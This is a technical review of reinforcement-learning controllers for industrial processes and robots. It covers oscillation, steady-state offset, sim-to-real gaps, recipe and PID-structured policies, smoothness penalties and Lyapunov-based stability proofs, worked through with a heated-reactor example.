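In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a very simple tracking task. The controller observes its distance from a goal and moves by exactly the amount it chooses. There is no noise or delay, and the ideal policy is a straight line with a slope of 1. The trained policies behaved more like an on/off switch and jittered around the goal. Mysore and colleagues think the policies learn this behaviour early in training, when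 large moves reach the goal quickly, and that later updates cannot undo it.

They also measured what switching costs on real hardware, a small quadrotor drone. The comparison was with Neuroflight, an earlier controller that other researchers had trained with PPO and a reward they had carefully designed to encourage smooth control:

| | Tracking error in simulation (degrees/s) | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current in flight (amperes) |
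|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |

A drone controller trained with reinforcement learning looked clearly better than PID in simulation. In flight, it tracked the pilot's commands about as well as PID but drew almost three times the current because its motor signals oscillated rapidly. It was the best of the agents trained this way, most of which failed to transfer to the drone. Chemical plants differ from drones, but similar oscillation could wear out a steam valve while the temperature record looked normal.

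The choice of algorithm has a less predictable effect. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) argues that methods such as SAC make oscillation worse because they reward varied actions. The results of Mysore and colleagues only partly agree. With 11 agents per method, SAC's actions were smoother than DDPG's on two of four simulated tasks and rougher on the other two. On the simulated reactor, Agyei and colleagues found that DDPG and TD3 moved the input less in total than the classical controller did, while PPO and TD-MPC2 moved it more. Mysore and colleagues also noticed that policies tended to be less smooth when they acted much faster than the system could respond, which could easily happen on a slow process.

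Filtering the output is an obvious fix, but it also delays the action. Mysore and colleagues tuned filters to work with a PID controller, but when they put them on a well-trained network in their simple task, two caused mild overshoot and oscillation. A third, a finite impulse response filter (a weighted sum of recent outputs), caused a complete loss of control. Penalizing abrupt changes during training avoids the added delay.

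### Settling at the wrong value

A loop can be stable and still settle away from its setpoint. Suppose a colder feed starts to cool the example reactor by 0.8 °C a minute. Holding the setpoint now takes 1.6 extra points of valve opening, but the policy $u = -3x$ adds steam only while the reactor is too cold. The temperature therefore settles 0.5 °C low. A higher gain shrinks the offset, but the offset would still be 0.4 °C at the stability limit of 3.8. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same effect in a robot climbing a slope under proportional control. The robot settles below its target speed because only a lasting error produces the extra drive force.

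A PID controller removes a steady offset with its integral term. A network can learn a fixed extra valve opening for a load that was always present in training, but a new load will leave an error. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) attributes such errors to approximate policies and finite training time, and argues that reward design alone cannot remove them. The researchers gave the DDPG actor a second output for each input it controls, summed that output over time, and added the sum to the ordinary action. This reduced the steady-state error by up to 52% on an electric drive and a voltage controller for a power grid.

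Even in the best case, about half of the error remained. Unlike the integral term of a PID controller, the integrator in Weber and colleagues' design stops whenever the network's second output is zero. An imperfect network can output zero while a small error persists.

The alternative is to give the network the accumulated error as part of the state. All the controllers that Agyei and colleagues compared had this information and reached zero offset on the reactor and on a real quadrotor. But the network also has to learn to use this information. If the simulator never varies, one valve opening always holds a given setpoint, and the network can learn that opening and ignore the accumulated error. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023), which studies the level in a water tank, therefore combines an integrator with training on many versions of the model.

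Varied training doesn't always work either. In flight tests of a fixed-wing drone, *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) found a steady error that was not consistently present in the simulator. The network had learned to use integral action against simulated disturbances, but this did not carry over to real flight. The researchers tried a pure integrator, different rewards and training with input disturbances, among other things, and some of these reduced the error but none eliminated it. Estimating the error and shifting the target by the same amount did work, and an ordinary outer integrator could automate this correction.

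The closest case to a large industrial plant is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports a policy that tracked its targets well in simulation. On the real machine, the plasma rotation followed the targets but with a steady error. The simulator had no actuator delays or lags, and its measurements were smoother than those available during the experiment.

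### What the sensors leave out

Two batches in the heated reactor can both be at 80 °C even though one is full of unreacted feed and the other is nearly finished. If the reaction gives off heat, a burst of steam might be dangerous in the first batch and harmless in the second. A policy that observes only temperatures will choose the same valve opening for both. This limitation is realistic because, according to *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concentration is hard to measure in real time.

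Delay creates a hidden state too, because the effect of a recent action has not yet reached the sensors. In the delay example, a controller that remembers its last action can calculate the current temperature from the old one:

$$x(t) = 0.9\,x(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-1)$$

Applying the gain of 3 to this calculated value brings the error factor back to −0.6, so the gain that made the oscillation grow is safe again, provided that 0.9 and 0.5 are accurate.

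Sababha, Font and Daqaq (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action*, tested this idea on real equipment. They mounted a cylinder on springs in a water channel, where the swirls shed behind it made it vibrate, and trained PPO to suppress the vibration by rotating the cylinder. The controller could act every 100 milliseconds, but the motor needed about 200 to reach full speed. Training on the rig converged in about an hour. With only the cylinder's position and velocity as the state, the policy learned slow rotations that suppressed up to 80% of the vibration. Adding the last two motor commands to the state led to faster rotations that suppressed more than 95%. The first policy was stable despite the delay because PPO had trained with the delay present and learned to rotate the cylinder slowly. Training in a simulator without the delay would not have pushed the policy towards slow rotations.

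A steep slope also makes the policy react more strongly to sensor noise. At a gain of 3, a reading that is 0.2 °C too high closes the valve by 0.6 points, which cools the reactor unnecessarily. If the noise is independent from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the true temperature in the example varies with a standard deviation of about 0.38 °C, compared with about 0.11 °C at a gain of 1. Training on noiseless readings doesn't penalize a steep slope for this effect, so the problem appears only when the policy runs on a real sensor.

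### When small disturbances grow

So far the test has been whether errors shrink near a fixed target. A batch reactor or a walking robot has no single resting point, so researchers instead compare two runs that start almost identically. The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast the gap between them grows. If the gap starts at a tiny size $d_0$ and has reached $d_t$ after $t$ steps, then over a long run

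$$d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \approx \frac{\ln(d_t/d_0)}{t}$$

The exact definition of the Lyapunov exponent takes the starting gap between two runs towards zero first, then lets the runs continue indefinitely. A negative exponent means the runs converge. In the example without delay, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size each step, so the exponent is $\ln 0.6$, or −0.51. With the delay, it is $\ln 1.22$, about 0.20. When the exponent is positive but the runs stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic, and nobody can predict its state far ahead from an approximate measurement.

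Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponent for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. They trained each method with three seeds on seven simulated tasks, shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and measured the distance between the original and shifted runs over 1,000 steps. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic. All three were chaotic on all four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah.

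Policies that scored well could still be sensitive to small changes in state. Dreamer V3 averaged 973 out of a possible 1,000 on the task of keeping the walker upright, but its Lyapunov exponent was 0.169. At that rate, a small gap between two runs doubles about every four steps and grows ten-thousandfold in 55. In one SAC example, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The two runs separated after about 50 steps and ended with noticeably different total rewards. With no controller acting, the exponent was zero on every task, so the sensitivity came from the policies.

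A later paper by the same researchers traces part of the problem to the reward. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso, which leaves the limbs free to move chaotically. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, took trained policies, recorded each one's best run, and trained them further with a reward for following that run in every observed dimension. These are some of the results, each averaged over three seeds:

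| Policy and task | Score before | Score after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid walking | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| SAC, walker running | 758.8 | 735.1 | 0.0841 | 0.0106 |
| PPO, walker walking | 960.5 | 903.8 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 27.6 | 3.7 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |

SAC's exponents fell by a factor of eight or more on all six tasks, with little effect on the scores. PPO's fell much less, and on one task rose. A low exponent alone does not show that a policy works well, since PPO's humanoid, in the last row, had a low exponent but could hardly walk.

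These figures all come from simulated robots, whose feet strike the ground and whose limbs swing freely. Neither paper includes a chemical process, and many processes damp small disturbances on their own, so similar exponents would be surprising in a heated tank. The point about rewards applies beyond robots, since a reactor reward that depends only on product and steam does not penalize the policy for letting the jacket temperature and liquid level drift.

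### When the plant differs from the simulator

A trained policy can fail when conditions in use differ from those in training, which researchers call a distribution shift. In the PC-Gym benchmark, Bloor and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG to handle disturbances to the simulated reactor within a set range. Within that range, SAC reacted aggressively and rejected the disturbances better than DDPG. When Bloor and colleagues applied a step to 375 kelvin, outside the range, SAC overreacted and caused a large temperature spike. New setpoints can cause the same problem. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested a conventional deep RL policy on a simulated process with three new setpoints, and the policy tracked poorly at the one outside its training range. In both cases the simulator was exact, so the failures came from how the networks extrapolated.

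On a real plant, a policy also faces errors in the model it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, distinguishes these errors from later drift, in which the machine changes while the simulator stays the same. Model error is easier to measure than drift because researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on the real machine. When Agyei and colleagues moved their controllers from a simplified model to a real quadrotor, total control effort rose three- to sixfold as the controllers responded to noise and air currents. TD-MPC2's rise time increased from 0.21 to 0.80 seconds. Every controller, including the classical one, still flew the test sequence, and the learned ones overshot less than they had in simulation.

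Another way to measure the gap is to train one agent on the machine and another in its simulator. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared two such agents, which adjust a controller's gains. On the real actuator, the simulator-trained agent's error was about 4% lower than the other agent's at 0.5 Hz, the slowest test signal, and 13% to 17% higher on the other signals. This loss is real but too small to call a failure. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), an agent with no previous contact with the real vehicle followed a varying speed command with an error of 0.91 metres per second, compared with 2.35 for PID. All three machines are fast and mechanical, so their operators can repeat a test many times in a day. Comparable paired measurements on a working chemical plant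 are much harder to find.

A simulator can also be too pessimistic. *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients* (2026) tuned conventional controllers for throttle valves, without deep RL, and repeated the experiments on a digital copy of each valve. For one valve, the copy predicted that friction would make the hand-tuned controller swing between 36 and 90 degrees around a 65-degree setpoint, but this did not happen on the real valve. The copy also ranked the tuned controllers in the reverse of their order on the real valve, so an engineer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong one.

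Drift is more troublesome because a policy can pass every test when it is deployed and fail later as the process changes. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) lists biofilm growth, planned maintenance and seasonal change as effects its plant simulator does not model. Changes in raw material can also shift the process. Suppose a more reactive feed gives off enough heat that deviations in the example reactor grow by 5% a minute without control, so the 0.9 becomes 1.05. A policy with a gain of 3 still shrinks deviations, since its factor becomes −0.45. But a network whose output is flat between 79 and 81 °C has a gain of zero there, so deviations will grow until the temperature leaves that range. The flat stretch was harmless with the old feed because deviations shrank without control.

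One response is to keep training on the plant. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023), which concerns a system that generates power from heat, warns that model error can significantly degrade a simulator-trained controller and proposes further training on the real equipment. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed policies should never stop learning, partly because hardware degrades. The usual alternative, training on many variants of the simulator, relies on engineers anticipating the changes and tends to produce cautious policies. For example, if the valve in the delay example could add between 0.4 and 0.6 °C per point, the gain would have to stay below 1.67 to be safe in every case.

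A policy that keeps learning can become unstable when a change it has adapted to suddenly reverses. Suppose deposits build up on the steam jacket until each point of valve opening adds only 0.3 °C, and the policy adapts by raising its gain to 5. With no delay, the error factor is again −0.6, and the reactor runs as well as it did when new. Then a maintenance crew cleans the jacket, the response returns to 0.5 °C per point, and the factor becomes −1.6, so the oscillations grow.

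## Does confining the network to familiar control structures help?

A direct RL policy can command any valve opening at any moment, so it can learn a slope that is too steep or settle off target. Engineers can narrow its choices by letting the network set only the numbers in a structure they already trust, such as the steps of a batch recipe or the gains of a PID loop. They can also leave the network in direct control and discourage or block abrupt moves.

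### Choosing a recipe instead of valve positions

The strongest case for a recipe comes from the simulated polymerisation reactor on which Brandner and Lucia trained their 288 direct RL agents. Water and monomer flow in while the reaction turns the monomer into polymer. A jacket and an external heat exchanger heat or cool the contents. A direct agent sets three physical inputs at every time step: the feed rate and the temperatures of the water entering the jacket and the exchanger.

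In the alternative design, PI controllers look after the temperatures and the agent fills in a three-phase recipe with 14 numbers:

| Phase | Numbers the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Slope of the feed ramp, reactor temperature setpoint, two controller gains, total mass at which the phase ends |
| 2 | New slope, setpoint and two gains, maximum feed rate, time limit |
| 3 | Final setpoint and two gains |

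The agent chooses one number at a time. Its state consists of the physical state of the reactor, the numbers chosen so far and the current step of the recipe. While it picks the five numbers for the first phase, the simulated reactor is paused and the reward is zero. The simulator then runs the whole phase, adds up the reward from every time step and gives the agent the total. The agent picks the next six numbers based on the state the reactor has reached. Unlike a fixed recipe, it can therefore adapt to the batch, but only between phases.

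This shortens the learning problem considerably. The violation counts in the study imply roughly 400 time steps per batch. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after 400 steps is discounted to about 2% of its value at the first decision, compared with 88% for one that arrives with the last of 14 choices. The critic also passes its errors back through 14 estimates instead of hundreds. Early, nearly random choices do less harm because the PI controllers still steer the reactor towards whatever setpoint they receive, and experts can restrict those choices to ranges they consider safe.

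Brandner and Lucia ran the same search for both designs, testing 96 combinations of algorithm and settings for each of three rewards. One reward favoured more product, another a shorter batch, and the third both. All three also penalised broken limits and large steps in the inputs. Almost all the recipe agents learned a good or at least reasonable policy, and the performance of the best ones had levelled off by 40,000 training iterations.

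The direct agents did much worse. To complete a test batch, an agent had to convert 99% of the monomer within five hours. Of the 58 direct agents that completed all 50 batches, only two broke limits in fewer than 5% of the states they visited. The best broke them in 1.54%, and its batches still took longer on average than a hand-tuned fixed recipe's. The selected recipe agents, one for each reward, broke no limits, and their batches were on average more than an hour shorter than the fixed recipe's. An MPC controller with an exact model of the reactor was faster still.

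### How much 50 clean batches prove

Even with zero violations in 50 batches, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. If a fraction $p$ of all batches broke a limit, and the batches were independent, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.058$. At that rate, a plant running 500 batches a year would average 29 violations. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 batches without a violation.

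The calculation also assumes that someone picked the agent before the test. If all 96 agents trained with one reward had a true failure rate of 5.8%, about five of them would pass 50 batches by luck. Brandner and Lucia evaluated every trained agent on the test batches, and if those results helped decide which recipe agents to keep, the selected agents need to be tested again on new batches. The test batches had different starting conditions from the training batches but ran on the same simulated reactor, so they don't test how the agents handle a sticking valve or an unexpected impurity. Brandner and Lucia left testing on a real plant for future work in the study, which they prepared for a 2024 workshop and posted in November 2025.

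It is also unclear how much of the saved hour comes from reinforcement learning. The fixed recipe used "reasonable" numbers chosen by hand. An ordinary optimiser could have searched for the best 14 fixed numbers in the same simulator, and that alone might have produced most of the gain. The study did not test this, so its results cannot separate the benefit of adapting to each batch from the benefit of tuning the recipe properly once.

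The gap between the recipe agents and the direct agents is harder to attribute to causes other than the design, because both used the same algorithms, settings and reward goals. About 80% of the direct agents could not reliably finish a batch. The search covered only SAC and TD3 with mostly default settings, so a more elaborate direct method might have done better, but it would have needed a very large improvement to match the recipe agents.

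### Learning only the gains

Most continuous plants have no recipe to fill in, but they have many PID loops, which are slow to tune by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2022), Lawrence and colleagues replaced the actor network with a PID controller and tested the method in a physical experiment. The controller's gains take the place of the network's weights, according to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*. The finished controller can run on the plant's existing PID hardware.

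The training step is the usual actor-critic one, but with very few numbers to adjust. Since the valve opening contains the term $K_P\,e$, the effect of the proportional gain on the critic's estimate is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial K_P} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\,e$$

Suppose the heated reactor is 4 °C too cold and the critic estimates that one more point of valve opening would add 0.5 to the future reward. Raising $K_P$ by one unit would open the valve 4 points further, so the gradient for $K_P$ is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and the gain rises. At the setpoint the error is zero, so the gradient is also zero. The program averages these gradients over many states and treats the other two gains in the same way.

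A deep critic can still overestimate values or diverge during training, which can produce bad gains. But engineers can see the gains and compare them with what they would expect, and they discard the critic, the only opaque part, after training.

When a controller has only a few parameters to learn, the critic is optional. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) uses a form of random search, which perturbs the policy that produces the controller parameters. On the heated reactor, a program might run one trial with a slightly higher gain and another with a slightly lower one. If the total rewards were −40 and −46, it would raise the gain and repeat. The method doesn't use bootstrapping, so the runaway estimates of the deadly triad cannot occur. Measurement noise can still make the wrong trial look better, and each trial takes a whole run of the process.

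Trials on a real loop need a safeguard against gains that make it oscillate. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps known baseline gains in reserve. The program scores each trial as it runs and switches back to them once the running score passes a chosen multiple of a benchmark. This cuts a bad trial short, but only after the process has begun to perform badly, and it helps only if the baseline gains can bring the process back under control.

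Another option is to train the agent beforehand on many simulated processes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022) does this with a family of simple processes that differ in gain, response time and delay. The agent can then tune a loop it has never seen, without further training. Engineers still have to know roughly how large the new process's gain and response time are to scale the agent's inputs and outputs.

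### A PID layer inside the policy

Because reactors are nonlinear, plants often use gain scheduling, in which a table supplies different gains for different operating conditions. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* replaces the table with a neural network. At each step the network reads the latest measurements and setpoints, along with those from the two previous steps, and outputs new gains. A PID layer then calculates how far to move each input:

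$$\Delta u_t = K_P\,\Delta e_t + \frac{K_P}{\tau_i}\,e_t\,\Delta t + K_P\,\tau_d\,\frac{\Delta^2 e_t}{\Delta t}$$

Here $e_t$ is the error, $\Delta e_t$ its change since the last step, $\Delta^2 e_t$ the change in that change, and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The network sets $K_P$ and the time constants $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ within fixed bounds.

In the ordinary PID formula, changing the gains can move the valve even when nothing has happened in the reactor. If the accumulated error is 20 and the network raises the integral gain from 1 to 1.5, the valve jumps by 10 points. The formula above avoids this by giving the change in the input instead of the input itself. All three of its terms are zero when the reactor is steady at its setpoint, so the valve stays put whatever gains the network outputs. Its middle term also keeps moving the valve while any error remains, unless the network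 sets that term's gain to zero. This supplies the integral action that a plain policy lacks.

The researchers tested the design on a simulated stirred tank in which substance A turns into the product B, and B then turns into C. One loop controls the concentration of B through the coolant temperature, and the other controls the volume through the inlet flow. They compared it with a network that sets the inputs directly and with a PID controller whose fixed gains an optimiser had tuned on the training setpoints. A score closer to zero is better:

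| Test | Network with PID layer | Plain network | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three setpoints, one outside the training range | −1.33 | −2.08 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured change in the feed | −1.38 | −1.76 | not tested |
| Setpoint near the highest possible concentration | −4.04 | not tested | −6.81 |
| The same, after training on a wider range | −2.07 | not tested | not tested |

The PID layer also allowed a much smaller network, with 16 neurons per layer instead of 128. Across ten seeds, training started from a higher reward. The test scores are reported without a spread across seeds, and the researchers call the benefit over fixed PID in the first test marginal, possibly because the PID controller was over-tuned.

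The third test exposed a failure that the PID layer could not prevent. Heating the reactor produces more B until the coolant reaches about 390 kelvin. Above that, the second reaction uses up B so quickly that further heating reduces it, and a controller that responds to a shortage of B by adding heat makes the shortage worse. In the heated-reactor equation, this is like changing the effect of the valve from 0.5 to −0.5. At a gain of 3, the error factor goes from −0.6 to $0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4$, so each error more than doubles every minute. Both the fixed PID controller and the network with a PID layer kept large positive gains and became unstable. Training the network on a range that included the point of maximum B fixed its instability, because it learned to lower its gain there. A familiar structure is therefore safe only if its gains are suitable, and a network can still choose bad ones outside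 its training range.

The study also does not show that a PID layer steadies actor-critic training, because the researchers trained their networks with particle swarm optimisation, which uses no critic. This method moves a group of candidate networks towards the best ones found so far. Training took about ten minutes on a laptop, but the stated settings come to about 820,000 simulated steps, which would take nearly four months on a real reactor with the same 12.5-second step.

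### Penalties for abrupt actions

Some processes have no suitable recipe or pairing of PID loops, and then the network may have to set the inputs itself. Training can still steer it away from the on/off behaviour that Mysore and colleagues saw in their simple tracking task. Their method, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the actor's ordinary objective $J$:

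$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\tilde{s}_t)\rVert$$

The temporal penalty compares the action at one step with the action at the next. The spatial penalty compares the action in the current state with the action in $\tilde{s}_t$, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strengths of the two penalties.

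On the heated reactor, the spatial penalty penalizes a steep policy, since the same noise moves the valve three times as far at a gain of 3 as at a gain of 1. A policy that switches from fully open to fully closed at the setpoint could change by 100 points there, so its penalty is by far the largest. Both penalties act directly on the actor's weights and do not depend on the critic learning to assign higher values to smooth actions.

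Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 agents for each combination. Average smoothness improved in all 16 cases, though sometimes only slightly. Rewards fell on some tasks and rose on others. On the pendulum task with TD3, for example, a measure of rapid variation in the control signal fell from 43.9 to 5.92, but the reward also fell, from −152.71 to −172.82.

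The trade-off was clearer on the real drone. Ten agents trained with CAPS drew an average of 4.86 amperes, 79% less than Neuroflight and 40% less than PID. All ten were fit to fly, whereas most Neuroflight agents were not. But their tracking error averaged 9.28 degrees per second, nearly twice that of either alternative. Using only the temporal penalty lowered the error to 7.82 but raised the current to 7.59 amperes, while using only the spatial penalty raised the error to 14.85. The comparison with Neuroflight does not isolate the effect of CAPS, because Mysore and colleagues also replaced Neuroflight's elaborate reward with a simpler one.

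The temporal penalty ties each action to the next, and so links all the actions in a run. *L2C2* (2022) observes that this keeps the policy close to a stationary one and that too much smoothing may prevent it from learning the best policy. For example, a batch reactor that has to heat its contents and then cool them cannot use a nearly constant valve opening.

Recent work on robots suggests a gentler way to apply the penalty. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped the spatial penalty and increased the temporal one steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn what earns reward before it has to act smoothly. Averaged over five simulated tasks and two algorithms, this cut the roughness score by 63.2% compared with unpenalised training. On one task, a four-legged walker trained with SAC,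 applying the full penalty throughout lowered the return from 3,656 to 2,572, while the rising penalty raised it to 4,251.

Ahn and colleagues prove that, even without the spatial penalty, the temporal penalty limits how far actions can differ between two states that may lead to the same next state, because it pulls both actions towards the same target. If nearby states often share next states, this also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. Their measurements mostly support this, except on one task. They also found CAPS less dependable than in the original tests. With SAC on the four-legged walker, it lowered the roughness score only from 2.286 to 2.264.

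A designer can also put the penalty in the reward, as Brandner and Lucia did. The penalty then influences the actor only after the critic has learned its effect. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that such penalties can even increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. Durkin and colleagues avoid this problem in HOFLON, whose optimiser applies the penalty directly as it picks each action.

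A large enough reward can outweigh these penalties. A smooth policy can also be wrong, since a gentle, steady drift towards 90 °C adds almost nothing to either penalty.

### Rate limits and output filters

A rate limit is a firmer measure that might allow the steam valve to move by at most 5 percentage points a minute, whatever the network commands. This prevents violent swings and reduces wear on the valve, but it doesn't stop small swings, since a valve that moves up and down by 4 points every minute never reaches the limit. It also slows the response to an emergency. If the reaction starts to run away when the steam valve is 60% open, closing the valve takes 12 minutes.

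An output filter smooths the commands instead of capping them, typically by averaging recent ones, and the delay this adds can destabilise a loop. Suppose the heated reactor has no sensor delay and the network has a gain of 3. Without a filter, each error shrinks to −0.6 of its size every minute. Now let the valve follow the average of the last four commands:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) - \frac{0.5 \times 3}{4}\,\big[x(t)+x(t-1)+x(t-2)+x(t-3)\big]$$

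The commands in the average are 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes old, so the filter adds a lag of 1.5 minutes. An error of 1 °C now swings to −0.86 °C after four minutes, 0.91 after seven and −1.06 after eleven, growing by about 3% a minute. The loop was comfortably stable without the filter, but is now unstable because the filter has lowered the highest stable gain from 3.8 to about 2.6.

The result depends on the filter and the process. A filter also weakens the controller's response to fast changes, which sometimes outweighs the lag. In the earlier example with a one-minute sensor delay, the gain limit was 2. It rises slightly, to 2.2, if the valve moves each minute to the midpoint between its last position and the new command. Engineers therefore have to test the filter and the policy together in closed loop. A smoother valve signal in a recording of past operation does not show that the loop will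 be stable.

Mysore and colleagues found that including the filter during training, so that the policy learns to allow for it, can stop the policy from learning at all. The filter's output depends on past commands, which the network does not see. Adding recent history to the network's inputs solved the problem on simple tasks but not on the drone.

### What the structure rules out

A recipe made of ramps and holds cannot reproduce every sequence of inputs that an optimiser might find. *Recipe‐Free Synthesis of Optimal Operation Trajectories for Batch Processes* objects that this restriction may exclude more efficient solutions. It proposes writing down the limits that were implicit in the recipe and then optimising without one, and it demonstrates this on detailed models of a batch reactor and a batch distillation column. Writing down every such limit is hard, because a recipe may have kept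 a reactor away from a dangerous condition for years without anybody recording the danger. If that limit is left out, nothing steers an optimiser or a direct RL agent away from the condition.

PID loops impose a different restriction, because each one connects a single measurement to a single input. This did little harm in the stirred-tank study, because the loops had almost no interaction. The researchers calculated how strongly each input affected each measurement, allowing for the other loop, and the matching pairs scored 0.9997, where 1 means that the loops do not interfere. In a distillation column, changing one flow can disturb the product at both ends, so separate loops may work against each other. A network that sets all the inputs together could in principle coordinate them, so the good results on the stirred tank may not carry over to a column.

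Giving up better solutions matters less if direct RL cannot reach them anyway. On Brandner and Lucia's reactor, the direct agents could in theory have matched MPC, but the best of them was slower than a hand-tuned recipe. Saving an hour per batch is still worthwhile for a plant that now runs on such a recipe, even if MPC with a perfect model would save more. The case for direct RL would be stronger on a process where it trains reliably and the recipe fits poorly.

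Readability also varies between these designs. With learned but fixed PID gains, engineers can read the whole controller. With a learned recipe, operators can see the reactor's target temperature and the end time of each phase before it starts, and they can reject a setpoint that looks wrong. They cannot see why the network chose 83 °C instead of 80 °C, because a neural network still makes that choice. The network with a PID layer is harder to follow because it can change six controller settings at each of 120 steps, which gives an operator 720 numbers in 25 minutes. The settings are familiar, but a sudden fall in the gain needs an explanation as much as a sudden fall in the valve opening would.

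Engineers can sometimes remove the network. If it outputs nearly the same 14 numbers for every batch, they can fix those numbers, test the recipe and run the plant without the network. If the numbers vary in a regular way, a short table or formula might reproduce them. If neither is possible, engineers can still read the recipe but can't tell why the network produced those numbers.

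## Can stability and safety limits be guaranteed?

Fifty test batches without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of about 6%. A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee because it covers every state in a region, but it applies only to a model of the plant and to the property being proved. Stability and safety limits are separate properties. The heated reactor could exceed its 90 °C limit by overshooting to 93 °C and then settle at 88 °C, or it could oscillate between 80 °C and 89 °C indefinitely without exceeding the limit.

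### Lyapunov functions

The usual proof of stability relies on a Lyapunov function, a number $V(x)$ that depends on the state and behaves like stored energy. If the target is at $x = 0$, the function has to satisfy

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) - V(x) < 0 \qquad \text{for all } x \neq 0$$

where $f$ is the plant model and $\pi$ the policy. The last condition is the decrease condition. As long as $V$ keeps falling and everything is continuous, the state has to approach the target.

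With a gain of 3 and no delay, each temperature error in the reactor example is −0.6 times the previous one. The function $V = x^2$ then works, because it falls by 64% every minute. With a gain of 1.8 and a measurement that is one minute old, it fails. An error of 1 °C leads to 0.9, −0.09 and −0.89, so $x^2$ rises almost a hundredfold on the last step even though the loop is stable. If $y$ is the error one minute earlier, a function that does work is

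$$V = x^2 - 0.9\,xy + 0.9\,y^2$$

which falls by exactly 10% every minute. Algebra produces this formula because the example is linear. For nonlinear processes there is no general recipe, as *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as $V$.

### Learning the function and checking it

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the policy and the Lyapunov function in three phases:

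1. The policy learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller that engineers compute from a linearised model. Training from random weights often fails to converge.
2. With the policy fixed, the second network learns to satisfy the decrease condition. Its training error at each sampled state is $\max(0,\ V(x^+) - V(x) + \delta)$, where $x^+$ is the next state and $\delta$ the decrease required.
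3. Both networks train together, while a search program looks for states where $V$ rises and adds them to the training data. A solver then tries to prove that no such states remain. If it fails, training resumes with the states that caused the failure.

The solver cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so it calculates bounds over boxes of states. For example, if the error in the reactor without delay is between 1 and 2 °C, the next error is between −1.2 and −0.6 °C. The current $V$ is then at least 1 and the next is at most 1.44, which does not prove that $V$ decreases. Splitting the box at 1.5 °C proves it, because $V$ goes from at least 1 to at most 0.81 in the lower half, and from at least 2.25 to at most 1.44 in the upper half.

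Bounds of this kind cannot settle the box that touches zero, however finely it is split, because the current $V$ could also be zero there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave out a small zone around the target, so their proof does not rule out small, persistent movements inside it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems using Neural-Network-based Lyapunov Functions* (2025) presents a method that also covers this zone.

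The region that the proof covers is also smaller than the region where $V$ falls. Suppose a solver has confirmed that $V$ decreases in the delayed example everywhere in the square where $x$ and $y$ are between −2 and 2. If the reactor is 2 °C too hot now and was 2 °C too cold a minute ago, the next error is 3.6 °C. $V$ has fallen from 11.2 to 10.1, but the state has left the square and the proof no longer applies. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states with $V$ below some level $c$, chosen so that all such states lie inside the square. A state that starts in this set cannot leave it, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. In the example, the largest such set is an ellipse that fills about 66% of the square.

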